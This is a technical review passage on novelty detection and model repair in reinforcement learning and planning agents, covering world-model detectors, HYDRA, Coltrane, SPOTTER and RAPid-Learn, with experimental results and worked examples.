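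Many reinforcement learning agents now train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent can then practise on predicted experience and needs less real experience. When the world changes, the predictions become less accurate, so the same network can be used to detect the change.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, wanted a test that needed no hand-set threshold. They argue that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what the novelties will be like. Their method uses DreamerV2, whose world model normally combines the agent's history with the current image to estimate the present situation. The detector compares this full estimate with three poorer ones, which use only the history, only the image, or neither. If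 D is the KL divergence between the full estimate and a poorer one, an observation is normal when

D(history only) ≤ D(neither) − D(image only)

Suppose that in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, D(neither) is 10, D(image only) is 4 and D(history only) is 1. The observation is normal because 1 is less than 10 − 4 = 6. Then the cars become invisible. The model still predicts cars from the history, but the image shows none, so D(history only) might rise to 8. This exceeds 6, so the agent reports a novelty. These values are illustrative, but Zollicoffer and colleagues did test the invisible cars.

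The method was compared with RIQN, an earlier detector that uses several networks to predict the next observation and accumulates their errors. For each novelty, a trained agent played 300 episodes without further learning. The table gives the average number of steps between the first visible sign of a change and its detection.

| Task | Change | World-model test | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.9 |
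| Kangaroo | Floors swap | 9.9 | 166.3 |
| Boxing | Only one arm works | 52.6 | 347.5 |
| CartPole | Small perturbation | 51.9 | 6.2 |
| Four-legged robot | Stronger damping | 112.9 | 103.0 |

RIQN was much faster in CartPole, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%. The rate averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the simulated control tasks. The world-model test's false-alarm rate was 1% or less in every normal environment. Even a 1% rate may be too high for long runs. If it applies to each step, 63% of 100-step runs would have at least one false alarm.

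The test had its worst results with the four-legged robot. When the damping of the robot's movements changed, a randomly chosen novel step would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

A world model can also flag an ordinary part of the environment as new because the agent never visited it. In one grid world, the agent had learned to go through a door from left to right, so its training included almost no views of the back of the door. The researchers then started it on the right and disabled the goal. The detector often flagged the view of the door instead of the disabled goal, and its accuracy was 49%. Accuracy rose to 91% after the researchers trained the agent from both sides. Reporting the door was reasonable under the agent-relative definitions of novelty, but it was a false alarm for an operator who wants to know whether the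 environment has changed.

Agents that keep learning after deployment present another difficulty, because their prediction error changes even when the world does not. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, therefore compares each new error with a moving average of recent ones. The detector, a standard method called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)

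Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds the recent average. The agent reports a change when the total exceeds 8. If z jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there, the total grows by 2.5 with each reading and passes 8 on the fourth. If z rises only to 0.4, the total stays at zero however long the rise lasts.

Yang tested this on a simulated walking robot that used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, and took a reading every 100 frames. When gravity doubled, the detector responded after 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no earlier false alarm. This is limited evidence about false alarms, since the runs started from the same trained agent. The detector would also miss a gradual change, such as slow wear in a motor, because the moving average would rise along with the error.

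*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that prediction errors typically rise later in an episode, especially near the end or when objects come into contact. If researchers test a detector by comparing errors before and after a fault introduced midway, it may therefore appear to work even if the fault has no effect. Comparing the errors with those at the same stage of a normal episode corrects for this rise.

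Some world models can help locate a change as well as detect it. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) altered the elbow of a simulated arm and found the largest prediction error in the elbow's rotation speed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks errors in predicted observations and predicted rewards separately, and treats an abnormal value of either as a change. An error in the rewards alone would suggest that the task had changed but not the robot's movements. These clues are less specific than the Monopoly agent's conclusion that the fine is now $23, because an error in the elbow's speed could come from a weak motor, a stiff joint or a heavier load.

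### Probing the world or asking for labels

Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that detecting and adapting to novelty differs fundamentally between interactive and perceptual domains. An agent in an interactive domain can act to gain information, while one in a perceptual domain has to request it, for example by asking for labels for unfamiliar images.

The ability to act helps an agent detect a change only if it takes an action that reveals the change. Thai and colleagues' agent missed some of the hard relation novelties for this reason. One possible change requires the owner of a colour group to improve all its properties equally, and cancels any uneven improvement. If the rule applies only to the green group, one of the most expensive, an agent that never owns the whole group gets no evidence of it. The agent could buy the green properties to test for the rule, but it might then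 run out of cash and lose. Holder and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploring for novelty and exploiting what the agent has already found.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, includes a similar case in which the simulator enlarges the agent's movements only when the agent takes one particular action. A detector that ignores the agent's actions receives occasional odd movements among many normal ones, while one that takes them into account finds an error every time the agent repeats that action. Neither can detect the change if the agent never takes that action.

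An image classifier has no equivalent of buying the green properties. It can detect that images fit no known class and group the similar ones together, but it cannot learn from the images alone what people call a group or whether two groups are varieties of the same thing. Liu and colleagues' example of a hotel greeting robot shows how an agent could get this information by asking a person. When a guest's face matches nobody the robot knows, it asks for the guest's name, takes several pictures and learns to recognize the guest from them.

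### Does an agent need to know what changed?

The greeting robot is part of a framework that Liu and colleagues call SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation). After detecting a novelty, the agent checks whether it is relevant to its task, characterizes it, and chooses a response while weighing the risk of a mistake. If necessary, it then collects labels and learns. Each characterization has its own response, so the robot greets an unknown person with luggage, ignores one without luggage, and notifies an employee about an animal. Liu and colleagues argue that without a characterization, the agent "wouldn't know how to *adapt* or *respond*".

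SAIL-ON's results seem to contradict this. Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that characterizing novelties did not significantly improve adaptation. They present these as lessons from the program and give no figures, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly results show how far detection and performance can diverge. In each cell, the first number is the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected the change, and the second is the share of games it won afterwards. Before any change, it won 76% of games.

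| Novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 40% / 71% | 47% / 65% | 48% / 29% |
| Attribute | 90% / 70% | 90% / 94% | 75% / 62% |
| Representation | 52% / 75% | 32% / 78% | 32% / 82% |

The agent missed about two thirds of the hard representation novelties but won more games than before. It detected more of the hard class novelties but won far fewer games. These rows involve different changes, some of which may have made winning easier. Comparing two agents on the same changes avoids that problem. On hard class novelties, the best competitor detected 24% of the changes, half as many as the agent, but won 43% of its games, more than the agent did.

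Resilience explains part of this. The fixed agent that Boult and colleagues tested in the simpler CartPole balanced the pole under altered gravity without updating its model. Thai and colleagues made a more direct comparison by switching off their Monopoly agent's novelty handling. The agent still won 68% to 76% of games, depending on the type of novelty, compared with 82% to 90% with novelty handling on. Most of the performance therefore came from sound general play, but novelty handling added 7 to 17 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from characterization, because the researchers switched off detection, characterization and accommodation together.

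An agent can also adapt before it reports anything. Its estimate for a loaded die changes slightly with every roll, and its rent forecasts can change with it. A sensible agent waits for much stronger evidence before reporting a novelty, because one false alarm spoils the trial, so its detection score may be poor even though it has already adjusted its play.

Conversely, an accurate report helps little if the agent has no suitable response. The CartPole3D agent detected every change in the balls' behaviour and correctly named the object and property involved. Its average score after these changes was 0.47, while a baseline with no detector scored 0.48. The agent did not use its report to change how it controlled the cart. Its designers suggest that it could start moving away from the balls earlier, but they did not test this.

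The labels may also be too coarse. In SAIL-ON's classification, "action" covers any new behaviour by other agents. Boult and colleagues note that the cart should avoid balls that attack it but seek out balls that help steady the pole. Both behaviours count as "action", so the agent cannot tell from the label which way to move. By contrast, the Monopoly agent can use the new $23 jail fine in its next plan without knowing which of the eight types of change it is.

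Liu and colleagues advise starting with the possible responses and working backward. A self-driving car can slow down, stop or swerve, so it needs to know whether an unfamiliar object is moving, and in which direction, more than it needs the object's name. If it cannot tell, it should slow down or stop as a low-risk default. Their claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because even in their framework an agent can respond to something it has not characterized. They also support the claim with examples, not with a comparison of agents with and without characterization. Since SAIL-ON's labels were not designed around the agents' responses, its finding is stronger evidence against those labels than against characterization in general.

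Yang's walking robot shows that a more specific description of a change can matter. After detecting a change, the agent can discard most of its old experience and learn from new data. When gravity doubled, an agent that did this later scored 459, compared with 256 for one that kept everything. When gravity increased by half, the agent that discarded most of its experience reached about 716, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900 because much of the old data was still valid. SAIL-ON's classification would give both changes the same label, although the agent should respond to them in opposite ways.

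## Repairing a model whose terms still fit

Suppose an agent's model gives gravity as 9.8 metres per second squared. The agent releases a ball and predicts that it will fall 4.9 m in one second, but it falls only 3.0 m. The model already has a term for everything involved, so the agent only needs to correct a value. However, two corrections fit what it saw. Gravity may be 6.0, or gravity may be normal and the ball may have started with an upward speed of 1.9 m/s. These explanations predict different falls after two seconds:

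- Gravity of 6.0: ½ × 6.0 × 2² = 12.0 m
- Upward starting speed of 1.9: ½ × 9.8 × 2² − 1.9 × 2 = 15.8 m

A second observation therefore distinguishes them. It would also reveal a mixture, such as gravity of 8.0 with an upward speed of 1.0, which predicts 3.0 m after one second and 14.0 m after two.

To automate this kind of repair, designers must decide how the agent measures a poor fit, which values it may change, and which changes it tries first. Two SAIL-ON agents, HYDRA and Coltrane, differ in these choices.

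### HYDRA's model and its test for errors

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent that plans with a model written in PDDL+. In its Angry Birds model, a bird's flight is a process and a collision with a block is an event. The model also includes assumed values for things the agent cannot observe, such as gravity and how much damage a pig can take.

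HYDRA works through the following steps in each episode:

1. It translates its observations into PDDL+ facts and adds the assumed values.
2. It chooses a task, such as which pig to hit.
3. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task.
4. HYDRA carries out the plan and records what happens.
5. It simulates the same plan in its model and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones.
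6. If they differ too much, it searches for a repair and uses the repaired model for its next plan.

The comparison in step 5 produces an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) × sum over i of γⁱ × (distance between observed and predicted state i)

Here n is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later differences less weight. Without it, small errors that build up during the simulation would dominate the score. In the ball example, suppose gravity really is 6.0, γ is 0.9, and the agent observes the ball after one second and after two. The original model's predictions are off by 1.9 m and 7.6 m, so C is (0.9 × 1.9 + 0.81 × 7.6) / 2 = 3.93. Adding an upward starting speed to the model lowers C to 1.54, while correcting gravity instead lowers it to zero.

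Each domain needs its own distance measure and threshold, which HYDRA's designers set by hand. For CartPole++, a version of CartPole with pushes in four directions, they use the ordinary distance between positions and angles, with a threshold of 0.009. Boult and colleagues rejected ordinary distance partly because it treats a different starting angle as a different world. HYDRA avoids that problem because its simulation starts from the observed state, but its score still depends on the units used for positions and angles.

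The Angry Birds model is much less accurate, so HYDRA compares only which pigs survive and how high each bird flies. A wrong prediction about a pig adds 50 points to the score, and the threshold is 10. HYDRA also waits until the score has exceeded the threshold for more than three levels in a row, or until a separate monitor has found equally persistent errors in its predicted rewards. In PolyCraft, the score depends mainly on how many objects the agent has collected.

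Some failures need a new plan but no repair. For example, a felled tree in PolyCraft drops a random number of logs, and the model always assumes the maximum. If HYDRA ends up with too few, it plans again from its current position.

### The search for a repair

HYDRA's designers list the numbers HYDRA may change and set a step size for each. In CartPole++, the cart's mass starts at 1 and changes in steps of 1, while the pole's length starts at 0.5 and changes in steps of 0.1. The search begins with the unchanged model. It tries every permitted step, simulates the old plan in each resulting model and calculates C. It then takes the most promising candidate and tries adding another step. A candidate's rank depends on C and the number of steps, so the search favours short repairs. It ends when C falls below the threshold.

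CartPole++ has 14 adjustable numbers, each of which can go up or down, so there are 28 possible steps. When the cart becomes ten times heavier, repairing the model takes nine steps. There are more than 10 trillion sequences of that length, although many lead to the same model. HYDRA can avoid most of them with a focused search, where every step in a repair must change the same number in the same direction. That leaves 28 sequences of each length, or 252 with up to nine steps. On a laptop, the unrestricted search took 19 seconds to find an adequate repair for the heavier cart, and the focused search took 1.34 seconds on average.

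The focused search assumes that a change has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues justify this by analogy with machine faults, where two failures at once are much rarer than one if parts fail independently. For example, if each of the 14 numbers had a 1% chance of changing, there would be a 12.3% chance that exactly one changed and a 0.8% chance that exactly two did.

The preference for short repairs is harder to justify because the number of steps depends on the step sizes. If gravity and starting speed both change in steps of 0.1, correcting gravity to 6.0 takes 38 steps, while adding an upward speed of 1.9 takes 19. Both repairs fit perfectly at one second, so HYDRA would rank the upward speed first there, even if gravity had changed. If the steps for speed were 0.01 instead, it would rank gravity first.

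### HYDRA's results

Mohan and colleagues chose changes that they expected HYDRA to detect and repair. In CartPole++, they compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two reinforcement learners, only one of which kept learning during the test. Each agent played ten trials of 30 episodes, and the cart became ten times heavier after the seventh episode of each trial.

Both planners fell to about 40% of the maximum score and both learners to about 20%. HYDRA returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes, while the planner without repair continued to do poorly. The learner that kept training needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%. One of HYDRA's repairs changed only the mass of the cart, adding 9.0, which made it exactly right. A person can read and check this repair, which would be difficult with a change spread across a neural network's weights.

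Doubling or quadrupling the force of each push immediately cut the planner's score by 80% to 90%. HYDRA recovered within a few episodes. When the true force was 20, it estimated 20 or 21. After the fourfold increase, its first repair was sometimes wrong, but it corrected the error with data from later episodes.

In the simpler CartPole experiment by Boult and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed agent tolerated a wide range of push strengths. This is probably because their agent chose one push at a time from the latest observation, whereas HYDRA plans up to 200 steps ahead, so its errors can build up. A wrong value that is harmless to one agent can therefore be serious for another, even in similar tasks.

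HYDRA's need for repair, and its ability to find one, depended on how much gravity changed. With gravity at 20, HYDRA played well without attempting a repair. At 40, it attempted one repair in 30% of trials and did only slightly worse. At 80, the cart and pole became uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept searching without finding a repair that restored control.

The team ran five trials of 30 Angry Birds levels each and increased gravity after the seventh level, which made the birds fall short. HYDRA could adjust its model's values for gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' resistance to damage. It recovered by the 28th level, but the time it took varied greatly between trials. The experiment didn't include an agent without repair for comparison, although the inconsistency score fell as HYDRA corrected its model.

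In PolyCraft, objects the agent broke down began to yield two, three or five times as many logs. HYDRA corrected its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 over trials of 50 episodes. Again there was no comparison agent, and extra logs help even an agent that does not expect them, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from repair.

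HYDRA can also change the order of its tasks without changing its model. The team tested this on Angry Birds levels where hitting the lower pig first would collapse a platform and block the shot at the upper pig. HYDRA normally aimed at the lower pig first, but after repeated failures it moved that task to the end of its list. Over five trials, HYDRA failed completely without reordering and recovered part of its success rate with it. It had only two birds for two pigs, so both shots had to hit, and it hit the upper pig only about half the time.

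### Coltrane's competing explanations

HYDRA applies the best repair it has found to its model, while Coltrane, from Charles River Analytics, keeps several explanations at once and updates its confidence in each. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes how Coltrane represents these explanations as probabilistic programs, which generate data by making random choices. Coltrane can work backward from real data to find which versions of the program could plausibly have produced it.

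Coltrane arranges these programs in layers. For a die, the bottom layer contains individual rolls. The layer above gives the probability of each face, and the next describes the type of die, for instance one with small whole numbers on its faces. The top layer can generate other types, such as a die with a face that sends the player to Boardwalk. A roll of eight rules out an ordinary six-sided die but not a die with larger numbers, so Coltrane can replace one layer and keep the layers above it.

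The number of possible dice is infinite, so Coltrane stores only a few hypotheses and allows that all of them may be wrong. When statistical tests show that none of them explains the data, it creates new ones by making small changes to the old, a process called program synthesis. Most earlier methods searched a whole language of programs for the best one, but Coltrane changes its old model only as much as the observations require.

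Suppose that Boardwalk's purchase price doubles. The change might apply to Boardwalk alone, to its colour group, to its side of the board or to every property. It might affect only the purchase price, both purchase and mortgage prices, or every amount tied to the property. The four groups of properties and three groups of amounts give 12 hypotheses. If Park Place, in the same colour group, then sells at its usual price, only the three hypotheses about Boardwalk alone remain. If Boardwalk's rent is also normal, two remain. A player can therefore learn something about prices it has not yet seen.

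Changes to the board's layout are harder. Coltrane could observe only game events during play, so it detected a changed layout when a player landed on an unexpected square. The cause might be an extra square, a missing square, or a swap of two squares, and Coltrane sometimes kept thousands of hypotheses before narrowing them down.

In PolyCraft, Coltrane can change an action's effects or create a special version of it. For example, it can split "break a block" into a normal version and a lower-effort one for when the agent holds an axe. HYDRA cannot do this because its repairs change only numbers.

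### Planning with the revised model

Coltrane chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates a move's value by simulating many possible continuations. In each round, the search selects a promising line of play, adds a move, simulates the game from there, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves in that line. In Monopoly, it weights the outcomes of dice and cards by their probabilities.

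Because random play is a poor guide to good moves, the search also uses heuristics, or rules of thumb. One favours property groups with a high ratio of rent to price, and another favours keeping enough cash to avoid bankruptcy. The heuristics use values from the model that Coltrane revises, so they change when it does. If the red properties cost a quarter as much and earn ten times the rent, their ratio rises 40-fold, and the search starts to favour them without retraining.

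Coltrane also calculates how much cash each player can expect to gain or lose from the current board. It updates this forecast when a property changes hands or when it characterizes a novelty. Simulated games stop after 100 game actions, or about 10 to 20 turns, and the forecast is used in place of simulating the rest of the game. In early tests, this raised the win rate significantly, partly because the results of long random games gave the agent little information about its current position.

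### Coltrane's results

Loyall and colleagues tested Coltrane on 11 changes to Monopoly that they had chosen themselves. For each change, Coltrane played 100 games with novelty detection off and 100 with it on. The table gives the number of wins.

| Change | Detection off | Detection on |
|---|---|---|
| Repair cards cost more | 45 | 38 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 45 | 40 |
| The dice have new odds | 52 | 50 |
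| Taxes rise | 40 | 41 |
| Virginia Avenue's rent rises tenfold | 45 | 48 |
| Railroads cost 4.5 times as much | 50 | 54 |
| The game uses a single die | 52 | 59 |
| Three properties change colour | 39 | 45 |
| Indiana Avenue's rents rise | 34 | 45 |
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and earn ten times the rent | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | 39 | 61 |
| Total, out of 1,100 games each | 484 | 545 |

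The overall win rate rose from 44.0% to 49.5%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. But the last two changes, which both created a large opportunity, account for 43 of the 61 extra wins and are the only ones with statistically significant differences of their own. The smaller differences may be noise. For example, Coltrane had seven fewer wins after the repair cards became more expensive, but it never detected that change in separate tests, so detection probably did not cause the drop.

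In those separate tests, Coltrane characterized eight of the 11 changes within two to four games, but it needed 25 for the new dice odds.

An independent team then ran about 120 trials of 20 games with hidden novelties. Coltrane reported novelty in 66% of the games that contained one. It won 50.0% of its games before the changes and 51.8% after them, which was about three times the rate of each opponent. The standard error of the later figure was 3.6 percentage points, so the increase is not clear evidence of improvement. Coltrane continued to play well after the changes, but this evaluation did not include a version with detection switched off, so it can't show whether detection helped.

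The independent results in PolyCraft were weaker. Coltrane detected 64% of the novelties but crafted the pogo stick in only 34% of the games that contained one. The designers' own tests suggest some of the reasons. Coltrane scored zero when fences surrounded the trees, because it moved by using the simulator's teleport command. It also scored zero when the outer wall changed material, although this should not have affected the task. The wall contained so many unfamiliar blocks that the planner seems to have run out of time. An agent that ignored this change might have done better.

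### Adapting without an explanation

*OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes another SAIL-ON agent, which used simpler rules. Its planner tries out changes to its own behaviour and keeps those that help. If it repeatedly fails to break a particular block, it stops trying that block. If breaking with an axe takes less effort, it prefers the axe. If an unfamiliar object seems to be in the way, it tries removing it. The last rule can deal with the kind of fence that defeated Coltrane.

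None of these rules requires the agent to work out why the world behaves differently. Musliner and colleagues conclude that such general strategies can be effective without an explanatory model, and Holder and colleagues similarly report that characterization did little to improve adaptation. But the rules do not provide a corrected value for planning many steps ahead. An agent can plan around a block it knows to avoid, but if it knows only that its last shot fell short, it still has to work out how to aim the next one.

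### Repair in a military simulation

Chadwick and colleagues adapted SAIL-ON's novelty types to Scenario Zero, the mission in which a fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. Their examples include:

| Type | Change in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|
| Objects | Civilian towns or embassies appear nearby, where the jet must not fire |
| Agents | Missiles gain range, or an armed defender guards the store |
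| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile or turns into a decoy |
| Relations | A launcher moves closer to an embassy, or a sensor stops sending data |
| Interactions | A mobile launcher approaches the jet, or a sensor sends false data |
| Environment | All forces must wait before carrying out an order to fire |
| Goals | The launchers try to destroy the jet instead of defending the store |
| Events | An enemy jet arrives partway through |

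These types do not indicate whether an agent could repair its model by changing a value. For example, longer missile range and an armed defender are both agent novelties. If the model has a term for range, the agent only needs to change its value, but if the model has no term for a defender, the agent needs to add a new kind of entity.

The simulation runs a series of battles and introduces the novelty after a chosen battle. Chadwick and colleagues proposed drawing missile ranges from bell curves with averages of 50, 55 and 60 km for easy, medium and hard novelties, but they began with fixed values. The curves overlap, so a range of 53 km could count as either easy or medium.

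An agent scores 1 if it destroys the store without losing an aircraft, 0.5 if it returns safely without destroying the store, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. Chadwick and colleagues treat 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and understood it well enough to abort. But an agent that aborted every mission would also score 0.5 without detecting anything. It would have the same average as one that succeeded half the time and lost an aircraft the other half. The team also planned to use SAIL-ON's separate measures of detection and recovery, which would help distinguish these cases.

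Chadwick and colleagues give no results for any agent. Mohan and colleagues cite a 2023 workshop paper by James Chao and others as evidence that HYDRA works in different domains. That paper tested a HYDRA agent in a high-fidelity wargaming simulator, but Mohan and colleagues report no scores from it.

The missile example also shows a danger in preferring small repairs. Suppose the model gives the range as 50 km, and a missile destroys a jet 51 km away. The loss shows only that the range is at least 51 km. An agent that makes the smallest repair will set the range to 51 km and may send the next jet past at 52 km. If the true range is 60 km, the agent will lose that jet too. An agent that keeps several hypotheses can plan for the longest plausible range instead. Loyall and colleagues suggest that Coltrane could act conservatively in this way when its explanations disagree.

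### What the permitted changes leave out

HYDRA and Coltrane can repair a model only through the kinds of change their designers allowed. HYDRA's published repairs adjust chosen numbers and cannot add a precondition, an effect or an action. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and were working on repairs that change the model's structure. Coltrane allows a broader set of changes, and *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as domain-independent. But its designers still had to decide which parts of each game could vary. Its method allows for a die with instructions on its faces, but the tested version modelled only dice with numbers.

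A wrong model can also fit the available data. HYDRA, for example, has no term for wind in Angry Birds. If a side wind blew the birds off course, changing gravity or the birds' speed in the model might still bring the inconsistency score below the threshold on one level. The repaired model would give the planner wrong predictions on another level where the wind affected the shot differently.

The argument for these restrictions is that an agent with few observations cannot choose reliably among unlimited possibilities. The restrictions are a practical case of what Langley calls inductive bias. In CartPole++, HYDRA had 14 numbers to consider, while the reinforcement learner had hundreds of thousands of weights to adjust. If each episode ruled out nine tenths of the candidates, three episodes would rule out nearly all of HYDRA's 252 focused repairs, but a trillion candidates would take about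 12 episodes. Loyall and colleagues also argue that novelties in a familiar domain usually involve small changes, so it makes sense to start near the old model.

Letting the agent change more parameters at once can even make a repair worse. Suppose the ball has a parachute and drifts down at a steady 3 m/s, so that it falls 3.0 m after one second and 6.0 m after two. No single change to gravity or starting speed fits both observations. If the agent may change both, it can fit them by setting gravity to zero and giving the ball a downward starting speed of 3 m/s. It would then predict that anything released at rest would float. If it may change only one, it finds no fit, and could infer that the cause lies outside its list.

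HYDRA's published algorithm does not use this signal, because it stops only when it finds a good enough repair. The restriction also works only if the right change is on the list. Mohan and colleagues selected changes they expected HYDRA to handle, so its recovery in six episodes shows how fast repair can be when the right change is listed, but not how often it will be. The assumption of a single cause is also doubtful against an opponent. For the 1999 air campaign against Serbia, Chadwick and colleagues list the anti-aircraft fire, troops better equipped than NATO expected, and missiles with unexpected control of their radar emissions.

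## Adding objects, actions and concepts the model lacks

A repair like HYDRA's adjusts numbers in the model, but some changes can't be described by adjusting numbers. In one Minecraft-like game, an agent crafts a pogo stick from sticks, planks and rubber, getting the rubber by using a tool called a tree tap in front of a tree. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes a change after which rubber comes only from a new object, the rubber tree, and only if the agent first places the tap next to it. The old model contains no rubber trees and no action for placing a tap.

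Such a change can involve three separate tasks:

- Receiving a label: the agent finds out that the world now contains something called a "rubber-tree".
- Learning what the thing does: the agent discovers that a tap placed next to the tree makes it possible to extract rubber.
- Forming a concept: the agent works out for itself that certain objects or situations belong together, although nobody has given it a label for them.

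An agent can label the tree without knowing how to get rubber from it. It can also learn to get the rubber without forming any concept that would help it recognize similar trees elsewhere.

Agents that combine planning with reinforcement learning represent each action at two levels. The operator is the planner's description of the action, with its preconditions and effects. The executor is the routine that carries out the action through small movements such as stepping forward or turning. A detector translates the detailed state of the world into the facts the planner uses. The planner may lack an operator, or it may have one whose executor no longer works.

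### Inventing an operator

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020) deals with a missing operator. An agent has to unlock a door in a small grid world, but a ball is in the way. The planner has operators for going to an object, picking it up, putting it down and using a key. Its model leaves out exact positions, so it cannot be used to predict whether the ball will block the door again when put down. No sequence of these operators is therefore certain to clear the door, although a suitable series of small movements would clear it.

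SPOTTER finds the missing operator as follows:

1. Plan: the agent searches for a plan that reaches the goal. If there is none, it starts to explore with small movements.
2. Check: after each movement, it tries to plan from its new position. At some point it happens to move the ball aside, and a plan appears: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
3. Work backward: it calculates what must be true for that plan to work. These conditions become the effects of a possible new operator.
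4. Learn: a reinforcement learner practises reaching those conditions and receives a reward of 1 when they hold.
5. Find preconditions: the agent looks for sets of facts from which the learner reliably succeeds. It then adds the new operator to the planner's model.

Step 3 applies one rule to each operator in the plan, starting with the last:

conditions before = the operator's preconditions + (conditions after − the operator's effects)

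In simplified form, the agent's goal is to open a door with a key. Before using the key, the agent must be holding it and facing the door. Before going to the door, it must be holding the key, and nothing may block the door. Before picking up the key, it must be facing the key with its hands free, and the door must be clear. Before going to the key, it needs free hands and a clear door. The new operator must therefore produce a state in which the door is clear and the agent's hands are free.

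Step 5 begins with complete descriptions of states and keeps the facts they share. Suppose the learner succeeds from two states. The ball blocks the door in both, but the agent faces the key in one and the wall in the other. Step 5 then keeps the fact that the ball blocks the door. The agent accepts this as a precondition if the average value of all states that match it is above 0.9.

A state's value depends on both how likely success is and how far away it is. SPOTTER discounts future rewards by 1% per movement. If an attempt ends when the learner reaches its target, a state 11 movements away is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and a state 12 movements away is worth 0.895. A routine that always works could therefore fail the test if it takes more than 11 movements.

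### What SPOTTER's experiments showed

The agent faced three puzzles in a row, lasting 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 episodes, and the team repeated the sequence ten times. In the first puzzle, the door was clear and the planner could almost always succeed without learning. In the second, the ball blocked the door. In the third, the ball still blocked the door, but the agent now had to reach a square in the far corner of the next room.

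SPOTTER earned more reward than three reinforcement learners without a planner, two of which could use the same hand-written executors. Those learners needed about 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to settle on a good solution, at least 20 times the length of the whole experiment. SPOTTER's performance did not drop when the goal changed in the third puzzle. It reused the operator from the second puzzle in a new plan, without further learning.

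The main advantage of adding an operator to a planner is that the planner can reuse it in combination with any of its old ones. A reinforcement learner's routine for opening the door does not directly help it reach a different square. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually does better on any single puzzle, because splitting a task into separate operators can make the solution less efficient.

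But the new operator transfers only to other goals in the same layout. Its executor is tied to particular grid squares, so it would fail if the door moved one square. The puzzles were also deterministic, so the same movement always had the same result. The researchers arranged them so that something learned in the second would be useful in the third.

In a further experiment, SPOTTER kept learning on the second puzzle for 50,000 episodes. By episode 29,500, one learner had produced 9,049 versions of the same operator, with identical effects and routines but different preconditions. Later versions tended to need fewer preconditions, and by episode 30,000 nearly all the early ones were redundant. An agent that accepts the first version can resume its task sooner, but that version may include unnecessary preconditions that prevent the agent from using it in situations where a later version would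 work.

Both options are slow compared with HYDRA, which recovered from a heavier cart in as few as six episodes. SPOTTER was given 20,000 episodes to learn how to clear a door. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is plausible because SPOTTER had to find a useful state by chance as it moved around, then learn to reach it reliably. That much trial and error would be impractical for Langley's underwater vehicle.

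### Learning a new way to carry out an old action

RAPid-Learn addresses a different kind of failure, in which the planner finds a plan but one of the operators fails when the agent executes it. With the rubber tree, the agent performs "extract-rubber" and gets no rubber. The agent then checks whether it has already learned a replacement executor for that operator. If not, it uses reinforcement learning to find one.

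The learner can combine the old small movements, any new actions and all the planner's existing operators. It succeeds if it produces the failed operator's effects. It also succeeds if it produces the effects of the later operators that depend on them and the planner can continue from there. In the rubber example, the solution is to stand one block from the rubber tree, place the tap next to it and use "extract-rubber". The agent stores this routine under the failed operator's name and returns to its original plan.

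Random exploration would waste many attempts, so RAPid-Learn favours whatever is new. At the start of some practice episodes, the planner takes the agent to a randomly chosen new object. One version of the method also adjusts the score of each action during exploration:

adjusted score = learned score ± c × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and c controls the strength of the adjustment. The sign is plus for new actions and for the operator that failed, and minus for everything else.

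Suppose c is 0.2, and after 200 steps the agent has tried "place-tree-tap" and "turn left" four times each. Their learned scores are 0.10 and 0.30. The adjustment adds 0.23 to the first score and subtracts it from the second, giving 0.33 and 0.07, so the agent places the tap. If it had tried each action 64 times, the adjustment would be 0.06. The scores would then be 0.16 and 0.24, and the agent would turn left.

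This rule assumes that the solution involves the new thing. That is sensible when a strange tree appears just as the rubber runs out, but it can mislead the agent if the new thing is unrelated to the problem. The rule also penalizes rarely tried familiar actions most, so an agent could be slow to discover that one of them now has a useful new effect.

Goel and colleagues report that RAPid-Learn needed less experience than reinforcement learners that transferred what they had learned before the change, and that it could handle several novelties at once. It can recover from prohibitive and obstructive novelties but may miss beneficial ones, because it starts learning only after an operator fails. If a supplier appears who offers the agent a shortcut, for example, every operator in the old plan still works, so nothing triggers learning.

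Storing the routine under the old name also leaves the planner's description of the action unchanged. If placing the tap removed it from the agent's inventory, for example, the description would omit this effect unless something else updated it. Without that update, the planner could produce a plan that uses the same tap twice.

### Combining reasoning with learning

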